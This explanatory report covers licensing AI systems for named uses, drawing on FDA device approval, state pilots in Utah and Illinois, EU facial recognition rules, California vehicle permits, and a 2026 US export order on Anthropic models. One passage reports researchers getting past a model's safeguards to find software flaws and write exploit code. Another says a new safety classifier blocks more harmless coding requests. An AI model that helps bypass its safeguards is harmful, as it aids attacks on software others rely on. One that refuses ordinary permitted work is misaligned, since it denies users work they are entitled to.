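# Licensing AI systems for approved uses, and verifying compliance when evaluations are undisclosed

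## What is approved-use licensing of AI, and what has to be verified?

An approved-use licence is a legal permission to operate an AI system only for the uses it names. The operator must apply to the regulator before using the system for anything else. The licence is therefore a positive list, unlike a negative list, which bans certain uses and allows all others.

Suppose a company sells a facial recognition product to public agencies. Under a negative list, a legislature might ban its use for detecting benefits fraud, but an agency could still use it to ticket speeding drivers or for a purpose the legislature hadn't foreseen. Under a positive list, the licence might permit only one use, such as matching faces against a specialised database of terrorists, which would rule out ticketing, fraud detection and any use an agency thinks of later. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who give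 this example in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), think a rational government would license the technology for some purposes and refuse it for others. When a new use appears, the legislature has to notice and ban it under a negative list, whereas under a positive list the operator has to apply and wait for approval.

A "use" includes more than the task a system performs. Researchers using data from Bing found that people who searched for information on Parkinson's disease moved their mouse with a distinctive tremor, too slight for a human observer to detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let health care providers draw that inference to offer early diagnosis, but would forbid it to any firm that intended to discriminate based on the result. The computation and the output are the same in both cases, so a list of approved uses has to cover the whole deployment scope: where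 the system is used, by whom, for which tasks and with which powers to act.

Negative lists are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 AI prohibitions, most of them concerning manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Some jurisdictions, including France and Singapore, rely only on absolute bans, while others permit an activity subject to conditions. Developers also keep their own negative lists, called acceptable-use policies. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the prohibited uses differ substantially between developers, and outsiders can see little of how developers enforce them. There are also private positive lists, such as the AI Pubs RAIL licence, which *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) describes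 as allowing research use only. But these are copyright licences, where the developer writes the terms and decides whether to pursue anyone who breaks them. An approved-use licence comes from a public authority, and operating outside it is unlawful even if the developer doesn't object.

### How a licence differs from registration, certification and liability

Registration lets a government know who is doing what, but no one has to wait for permission. In certification, an assessor confirms that a firm or product meets a standard. Certification is often voluntary, and firms without it may still sell. (The "type certificate" that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues for an aircraft design is effectively a licence, despite its name.) Voluntary frameworks are less demanding still. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the AI Risk Management Framework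 of the US standards institute NIST creates no approval requirement of its own. A hospital could follow that framework fully and still not know whether it may deploy a system.

Liability applies only after harm has occurred. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt (2017) gave three reasons to expect it to work badly for machine learning. First, courts have a workable idea of what negligence means for a person but not for an algorithm. Second, harms are hard to trace to a cause, since a hiring system might discriminate because of a programming error, skewed training data, or bad luck. Third, responsibility is divided when one company writes the code, another sells the data, and a third puts a human in the loop.

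Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that a regulator that waits until millions of people use a product can do harm whether or not it then bans the product. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many users had come to depend on the services and were distressed to lose them. They want liability and inspection to continue alongside licensing, because a firm can get a licence by promising to meet standards and then abandon them.

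### Licensing a company, a model or a deployment

A licence can cover an organisation, a model or a deployment. An organisation licence covers a firm's management and security, and need not mention any particular product. European banks, for example, need authorisation to operate, and supervisors can withdraw it. A model licence covers one trained model wherever it is used. A deployment licence covers the use of a model in a particular setting, and an approved-use licence is of this type.

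*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Daniel Djan Saparning, 2026) gives the most formal definition of a deployment, S = (M, D, A, H, C, U): the model, the data used in training and operation, the actions open to the system, the role of humans in its decisions, the controls for overriding it or shutting it down, and the intended use. Changing any element makes it a different deployment for the regulator, even if the model's weights stay the same. The same deployment can also be lawful in one jurisdiction and unlawful in another.

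Saparning then proposes a decision rule. Assessors score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and the regulator approves it only if the lowest score reaches the threshold for that field and jurisdiction. Good behaviour in tests therefore cannot make up for a shutdown mechanism that fails. Saparning defines risk as expected harm, so before anyone could use the rule, the risk scale would have to be reversed to give high scores for low risk. Otherwise, the most dangerous deployments would pass most easily. A larger problem is that the rule depends on tests good enough to produce these scores.

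### Where the idea came from

Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. A federal agency would have to approve certain complex algorithms before sale, and applicants would have to show that they were safe and effective "for their intended use". In his example, the agency approves a cruise-control algorithm for highways only. Anyone who used it elsewhere or marketed an unapproved algorithm would face legal sanctions. Tutt used the history of drugs to argue for acting early. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people in the United States, and Congress introduced pre-market review the next year. Thalidomide is more directly relevant to use-by-use approval, because the American manufacturer began selling the drug to pregnant women for nausea without having tested it for that use.

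Malgieri and Pasquale justify licensing differently, arguing that the usual protections place too much of a burden on the people affected. People with jobs and families can't track down every company whose AI holds information about them, and consent means little when a technology is built into every car. Requiring explanations doesn't solve the problem, because for some deep learning systems nobody can give the specific reasons for an individual decision. Fines do little to deter firms that treat them as a cost of doing business.

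They therefore ask for justification rather than explanation. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, while a justification proves that the system meets a norm. They find the norms in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires among other things that data processing be fair, accurate and limited to a stated purpose. The GDPR also makes the organisation processing the data demonstrate its compliance, and the two scholars read this as a rebuttable presumption of illegality. They would extend that presumption to high-risk AI, which would be unlawful until the provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. In an earlier working paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they called this "unlawfulness by default" and proposed that developers first assess their own systems, then apply for approval only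 if the assessment shows high risk.

Malgieri and Pasquale expect resistance to licensing. In the United States, firms may claim that processing information is protected speech, as the facial recognition company Clearview AI did against an Illinois privacy law. The court in that case applied only an intermediate standard of review. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to the permit that a city requires for a parade. They answer concerns about small firms by saying that regulators can begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, though they concede that a start-up that scores students can do as much damage as a large company. Reversing the presumption moves the burden of proof to the developer, but somebody still has to check the proof, a harder problem that they discuss less. They conclude that regulators will have to define the permissible purposes, and that enforcers will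 need new tools to see that firms keep to them.

Other proposals would license the models themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, covers models capable enough to threaten public safety. Such models can have dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee, and thieves can copy them before any authorised use begins. The paper therefore considers requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and possibly another to develop one, but warns that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme modelled on aircraft approval. A regulator would authorise each large training run, agree a list of requirements with the developer, check the test results and issue a "deployment card" with the legal conditions of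 deployment. These conditions could depend on the use, so a model that only trusted employees will use inside the company might face fewer requirements on bias than one open to the public.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licences for training runs above 10^25 computing operations, large data centres, and applications built on a licensed model. The application licence is not an approved-use licence, because approval would be automatic unless the application significantly raised the model's capabilities. A developer could therefore move a chatbot from homework help to parole decisions without any review of the new purpose.

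Tutt, Malgieri and Pasquale, and Saparning license uses, or systems for a use. Anderljung and colleagues license models, *Certified Safe* licenses models with conditions on their setting, and ControlAI bases licensing mostly on capability. They disagree about where the danger lies. If it lies in what a model can do, a list of approved uses gives little protection, because someone who steals the model will ignore the list. But if the danger depends on the setting, approving the model does little to ensure that its uses are acceptable, since the same face-matching software can be tolerable at a border and intolerable at a protest. A government could require both kinds of licence.

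### Three claims to check

Whoever holds an approved-use licence is in effect making three claims, and any of them can be false while the other two are true.

**The regulator has to verify that the evidence for approval was sound.** The applicant normally runs the tests and has a strong incentive to pass. To guard against fraud, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator observe some experiments, repeat a sample of others without telling the applicant which ones, and build up a private set of tests over time. Honest tests can also mislead. Good results at a well-lit airport gate are weak evidence of how a system will perform with a street camera at night, so the regulator also has to check that the evaluation matches the use on the list.

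A regulator has to verify that **the system in service is the one assessed**. Aviation handles this with a separate approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, while a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build duplicates of it. An AI model is trivial to copy perfectly, but a provider can replace the model behind a product name overnight. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou which found that ChatGPT had become markedly worse at identifying prime numbers. An evaluation applies to a snapshot, meaning one fixed version of a system. It no longer applies to the system in service after a silent update, which changes the system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. The regulator therefore needs a chain of custody, meaning evidence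 that links the system evaluators tested to the one now answering users. This evidence has to cover more than the model, because new tools or weaker human review can change a system just as much.

**Uses stay on the list.** This claim concerns conduct, often that of a deployer the developer barely knows. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, describes platforms that run models, admit only identified customers under documented terms, and can revoke their access. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, requires customers to consent explicitly before they can use advanced models such as Claude Mythos. These controls determine who gets access, but they do not show what a customer does with the model's answers.

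Verifying the claim about uses also requires checking that the operator has declared every deployment. An inspector could have perfect logs from ten declared deployments and still not know about an eleventh, which may well be inside the developer's own offices. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, first among the obstacles to its scheme, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company might never release a model and instead use it to develop intellectual property. Full declaration is the hardest of the four things to establish, because the regulator needs grounds for believing that no undeclared deployment exists, whereas an inspector can check the other claims by examining a file or a machine.

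### Withheld from whom?

Developers keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves, and "undisclosed" covers several situations. In the mildest, the regulator has the results but the public does not. Licensing can still work because the regulator has seen the evidence, but the people affected by the system are left without it. Malgieri and Pasquale objected that the draft EU AI Act kept the documents behind a conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) strictly confidential, so nobody could use them to contest a decision or lodge a complaint. The remedy is to publish some or all of the evidence. Tutt, drawing on an earlier book by Pasquale, treats depth, audience and timing of disclosure as separate choices. A regulator could immediately give the full file to a few outside experts and publish a summary that leaves out details that would expose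 trade secrets or help an attacker.

If a developer withholds evaluation results, the regulator needs legal power to obtain them, since it cannot publish summaries of results it does not have. Anderljung and colleagues suggest powers to demand documents, inspect sites and require audits. Licensing also lets the regulator refuse an applicant who leaves out evidence, whereas in ordinary enforcement missing evidence favours the company because the authority has to prove a breach. Under Saparning's scheme, a missing item of required evidence leads to denial or human review before any scoring starts. Neither power reaches evidence that the regulator does not know about, so Anderljung and colleagues also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers.

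An auditor can be denied access even when the regulator has it. Auditors often work under contract to the developer and see only what the contract allows. Saparning describes AI audits as typically ad hoc, non-binding and commissioned by the vendor. A regulator's general power to request documents does not give the auditor access, so the auditor needs its own right of access. A government can make this right a condition of the licence and pair it with a duty of secrecy. Tutt saw a benefit for companies in such an arrangement, since an outside body could certify code or training data without exposing either to competitors.

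Sometimes the developer has no result to disclose because it never ran the evaluation. A right of access doesn't help in that case, and the regulator can only order the evaluation or run it itself.

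## Where do governments already approve AI use by use, and how has it gone?

The longest record of approving AI use by use is in American medical devices. Anyone who wants to sell a device must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective for a particular use. The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. By August 2026 it had cleared 1,357, 78% of them for radiology, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

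How much evidence the FDA requires depends on the route. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, with direct proof of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of lower-risk devices can take the De Novo route. Most other devices go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, from December 2024, found that 853 of 876 AI devices had come through 510(k).

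### The intended use binds the seller

Each authorisation comes with a statement of intended use. A company might have clearance for software that spots suspected bleeding on adults' head scans and moves those scans up the radiologist's queue. If it starts selling the same software to diagnose strokes in children, it needs a new authorisation because that is a new use, even if the code is unchanged.

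A device's intended use depends on what the seller intends. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) counts labels, advertisements and spoken statements as evidence of that intent, along with the product's design and the circumstances in which the seller distributes it. A sales representative can therefore create a new intended use by promoting the device for it, whatever the label says. The National Law Review explains that if the seller's intended use differs from the authorised one, the device can become "misbranded", which exposes the seller to civil or criminal penalties. A distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply adequate labelling for it.

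Under the 2021 wording, however, a firm is not treated as intending an unapproved use merely because it knows that clinicians are using its device that way. For example, a cloud software vendor could see in its logs that hospitals were running children's scans through a product approved only for adults, and this knowledge alone would not put it in breach.

Clinicians can use a device outside its approved uses because Congress chose not to let device law govern medical practice. Since 1997, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) has protected a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The same section keeps the ban on promoting unapproved uses. The FDA's list of approved uses therefore mainly restricts the company that sells the device, rather than the clinician who uses it.

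In December 2022, Congress narrowed clinicians' freedom to use legally marketed devices for unapproved purposes. The year before, a federal appeals court had struck down an FDA ban on using electric-shock devices to stop patients from injuring themselves, ruling that the agency could not ban one use of a device that stayed legal for others. The FDA can now ban a device for a specific use if that use involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. If better labelling could fix the problem, the agency must first give the manufacturer a chance to provide it. Once a ban is in force, the device is no longer "legally marketed" for that use, and clinicians lose their legal protection for using it that way. In effect, clinicians can use a marketed device for any purpose the FDA hasn't banned, while sellers can market it only for approved uses.

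### Approving changes in advance

A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to seek FDA review again. This suits AI poorly because developers often want to retrain a model as new data comes in. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan for later changes along with the device. The first plans appeared in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes them as especially useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

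The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the modifications the company expects to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. Suppose a company that sells software for finding nodules on lung scans expects to retrain the model for a new brand of scanner. Its plan could specify the training data, a fixed test set and a minimum detection rate. Under that plan, the company could release the retrained model without another submission only if the model reached that rate.

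The statute prevents some abuses. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it. The FDA can also set performance requirements and require the company to update labelling and give notice if the device stops working as intended. A company that uses an earlier device as a predicate has to compare its new product with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, a series of small changes could produce devices very different from anything the agency had reviewed.

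A plan weakens the link between the system that was assessed and the one in service. After the first planned update, hospitals are lawfully using a version that FDA reviewers may never have seen. The agency has approved a test that the company will run on itself, so its assurance depends on the company running that test honestly.

### How much of the evidence is public?

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorises, and several research teams have reviewed these summaries in bulk. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The summaries gave no study design for 46.7% of the devices and no sample size for 53.3%. Only 31 devices (4.5%) had any demographic description of the people studied. Of the 368 summaries that named a study design, only six described a randomised trial. Most companies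 had not put their test data online, and 60.6% of the devices had no associated peer-reviewed paper.

A second count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024. About half had a clinical performance study reported in their summaries, and about a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. The 510(k) route allows clearance without such a study because a company can often show equivalence to a predicate device with laboratory tests alone.

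Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, asked whether outsiders could judge a device's trustworthiness from the public record. They downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and searched them for keywords. Seven reviewers then checked whether each hit was real evidence on one of six principles: fairness, universality (whether the device works at other sites), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Of the 519 summaries in the final analysis, 24.7% had no evidence on any principle, and no summary had evidence on all six. Evidence on robustness was the most common, appearing in 57.6% of summaries. Only 8.3% had evidence on traceability, which includes records of where the data and model came from and logs of their operation.

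The headline figure probably makes the record look better than it is, because Salih and colleagues had already excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. With those included, about 65% of all 1,105 summaries had nothing on any principle. There was also little sign of overall improvement. Summaries from later clearance years were not significantly more likely to be fuller, although the share of analysed summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

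All of these studies measure only what the public can read. The FDA may have seen much more, so a thin summary doesn't show that its review was thin or that the device is bad. But a hospital deciding whether a product will suit its own patients has only the summary and whatever the vendor chooses to share. Even the complete file might not show whether the product would help those patients, since Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only three devices tested on patient outcomes.

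### How common is off-label use?

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians use AI devices off-label. Clinicians don't report off-label use to the FDA, and vendors have no general duty to count it. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it is about children.

Off-label use of drugs and devices is widespread in paediatrics because most products have no specific authorisation for children, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026). *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (March 2026) found that only 42 AI devices, or 4.4%, were labelled for patients under 18. A children's hospital that wants AI will therefore often have to use a product designed for adults, which can cause errors. Baylor gives the example of an algorithm for assessing thyroid nodules that was developed on adults and had low specificity, so it wrongly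 flagged many harmless nodules.

It is often unclear whether a use is off-label. *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) reported that nearly 60% of the statements in the March 2026 study did not mention the patient's age. If a statement says only that the software analyses chest X-rays, a radiologist could reasonably believe that a six-year-old's X-ray is covered. Researchers also have trouble telling which devices are authorised for children. The December 2024 study classed 149 of its 876 devices that way, over three times as many as the later study found on a longer list. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a 2024 review of commercial products, also found many incomplete or ambiguous intended-use statements, and warned that this makes off-label and mistaken use more likely.

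Some sellers also go beyond what regulators cleared, although the evidence is narrower. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with their 510(k) summaries to see whether companies advertised AI capabilities that the clearance didn't cover. They judged 12.6% of the devices discrepant and another 6.7% contentious. The study provides little evidence about sales for the wrong disease or the wrong patients.

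Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* covers tools that an employer has not approved, so its figure doesn't measure how often AI is used outside the uses a government has approved. A doctor who uses an FDA-cleared device exactly as labelled can still count as an "unauthorised" user in that survey if the employer hasn't approved the device.

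### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

An intended-use statement works best for software with one input and one output. MedTech Dive noted in August 2026 that a generative model accepts almost any question, which makes the boundaries of its intended use harder to know. In September 2026 it reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on 19 October.

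The paper would score the risk of each software function on two axes: how independently the function acts, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence, which are giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) contrasts software that gives a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event with software that tells the patient to go to an emergency department. The second is riskier on the independence axis because it is more directive.

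Lenz likens the scheme to ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical-device risk, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The likeness is only partial, because a device's independence affects how likely an error is to get past a human but not how often the device makes errors, which has to be established by testing. An advisory tool that is often wrong could do more harm than an autonomous one that is almost never wrong, particularly if busy clinicians accept its advice without checking.

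Other factors could also move a function up or down the scale. Patients may be less able than professionals to spot a bad answer, and generalists less able than specialists. A tool that decides when to escalate care can do harm by escalating too late or too readily. Long conversations are the hardest case for use-by-use approval, because the product can move from informing users to directing them while its intended-use statement stays the same. For example, a chatbot might begin with general information about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the user to stay at home.

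For testing, the FDA borrows from how the medical profession trains and assesses doctors. The developer first benchmarks the finished device on reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour, and checks that its performance carries over to new settings. For an agent, the tests would also cover whether it can safely plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Benchmarks can miss problems that arise from real users, workflows or patient populations, so the paper adds clinical confirmation. This could mean running the device on past patients' data, having clinicians judge its answers, staging interactions with standardised patients, or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live clinic but its output doesn't affect care. Prospective studies remain an option, though the FDA says it may not need one in every case.

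The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks periodically or having clinicians review a sample of outputs. The argument for this is that no finite set of tests can cover an open-ended system. But patients would bear the risk while evidence was collected, and the approach depends on the monitoring actually being done. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

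Many of these devices would run on a model that another company owns and can update. The manufacturer might not learn of an update until its product behaves differently. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. It adds that the FDA is asking which contracts and technical controls could reveal such changes. The FDA's options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before release. The FDA's discussion paper also suggests that model developers could submit confidential master files to the agency, but a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported.

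Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which generative products count as medical devices, or how much evidence each region of the risk grid would require. Lenz's complaint is more basic. Developers need acceptance criteria before they can test a device, and the paper doesn't explain how to write them for a product whose answers vary. Formal policy could take years. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years after that.

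### Prescriptions, therapy, policing and driving

Utah has gone further than the FDA in letting software act, though for a much narrower list of uses. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A state programme allows this by relaxing particular rules for a company in exchange for agreed safeguards. The pilot covers existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectable medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone.

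Before the launch, Doctronic offered evidence that its system had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but the use Utah approved was renewing prescriptions. Urgent care mostly involves diagnosing new complaints, whereas a safe renewal depends on noticing that an old prescription no longer suits the patient, perhaps because of a new drug or failing kidneys. The 250 supervised renewals are better evidence because they test the approved use. Even so, 250 cases could easily include no instance of an error that occurs once in a thousand.

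Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lists what licensed therapists may use AI for. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work such as keeping records and analysing anonymised data. Therapists who record or transcribe sessions for the supplementary work must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and it may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it.

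The Illinois law doesn't require anyone to apply for permission. A therapist can adopt any note-taking product that fits the list, without any official having tested whether its notes are accurate. The state's professional regulator can investigate violations and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each. This system is cheap to run, but enforcement depends heavily on somebody noticing a violation and complaining, and clients may not realise that software wrote their treatment plan. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, so a chatbot company has a reason not to describe its product as therapy.

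The European Union's rules on live facial recognition are the strictest of these schemes, because police need approval for each operation. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

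Even these uses are unlawful unless the member state has passed a law allowing them. A court or independent authority must also authorise each use in advance, after deciding that it is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If their request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. National authorities report yearly to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures.

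A judge who approves a search for one kidnapped child can weigh that use well, but will usually know little about the software's error rate. The rule's scope is also disputed. Article 5 covers live identification, while searches of recorded footage face looser requirements. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to let police use facial recognition to identify people attending banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Critics called this a breach of Article 5, and much of the argument was about whether a search made shortly after filming counts as "real-time".

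California's permits for automated vehicles define the approved use most precisely. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To deploy, a manufacturer must define the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself. The manufacturer must also certify that the automated mode can't operate outside that domain, and it needs the DMV's approval to extend it. Mercedes-Benz's 2023 permit for its Drive Pilot system allowed automated driving on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. It excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain. A manufacturer can program a car to enforce many of these limits because the car can measure its speed and position, but software has no comparable sensor to detect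 whether a user is asking for therapy.

In California's best-known failure, the DMV relied on a company to show it what had happened in a crash. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV said Cruise first showed its officials video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, citing the safety risk and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. The DMV could stop the service within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

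### Approving users: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government improvised a different kind of list, one that named users. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Press accounts confuse this history; an article carried by Mondaq, for example, dated Mythos 5 to April.

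On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

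The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a White House official described the order to Politico as a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

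Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

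The passages of the 26 June letter quoted by Axios and Semafor specify who may have Mythos 5 but don't limit what they may do with it. Under those terms, an electricity company on the list could use the model to repair its own software or to probe a competitor's. The restriction to defensive work came from Anthropic's partner programme, so the government was relying on a private company's list of permitted uses to limit how the model was used.

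Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the June order partly to a use-based rule, which covers exports that might end up serving military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The law firm also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally did not. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

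A list of users is useful in an emergency because officials can draw one up in days and a provider that knows its customers can enforce it by controlling accounts. But the government had no public test for adding an organisation to the list or for restricting a model. The Atlantic Council wants published criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm before any order restricting a model, and automatic expiry after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal.

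The terms of Fable 5's return were also settled privately. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

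## What would a licence that names permitted uses have to say?

Eastmere is an invented hospital group that wants a licence for an AI assistant. Its staff and patients would send the assistant about 2 million requests a month, for three purposes: drafting discharge letters, translating patient leaflets, and renewing prescriptions for listed drugs. The licence has to be clear enough for a ward manager to follow, and for an inspector to decide whether any request fell outside these purposes.

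There is little existing wording to copy. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, examined 77 clauses from seven AI copyright licences and found that nearly all prohibit a use. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, list four essential parts of such a licence: the owner, the person receiving permission, the property and the restrictions. A public licence needs more, because the regulator is approving a whole deployment. The closest existing template is the contract behind Utah's prescription pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state and Doctronic signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

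### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

The licence has to identify the model version it covers, the standing instructions that version runs under, and the tools and databases connected to it. The Doctronic agreement names no model version. It also incorporates a proposal in which the company promised to feed clinical outcomes back into training and to update safety parameters regularly. The software renewing prescriptions in September could therefore differ from the software doctors had checked in February, without obviously breaching the agreement. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this kind of "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once a customer has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

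The licence would have to describe each task in a way that two readers would understand alike. "Translating leaflets" could mean translating a printed leaflet the hospital has already approved, or whatever a nurse types in at the bedside. McDuff and colleagues point out that a translation system with a high error rate may be harmless for recreation and dangerous for medical documents. If the licence permitted only "documentation", Eastmere could argue that a suggested change of dose was just part of a discharge letter. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US advocacy group, exempts documentation software from licensing unless somebody is likely to rely on it for a decision about a particular patient, as a family doctor relies on a discharge letter when deciding which medicines to continue.

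The people a system affects are often not the people who use it. A pharmacist may operate the assistant, but its decisions affect a pregnant patient who never sees it. If the licence named only the users, the pharmacist could renew drugs for patients on whom nobody had tested the system. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, which covers psychiatric maintenance drugs, addresses this by requiring the system to hand the patient to a human clinician at any sign of pregnancy, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

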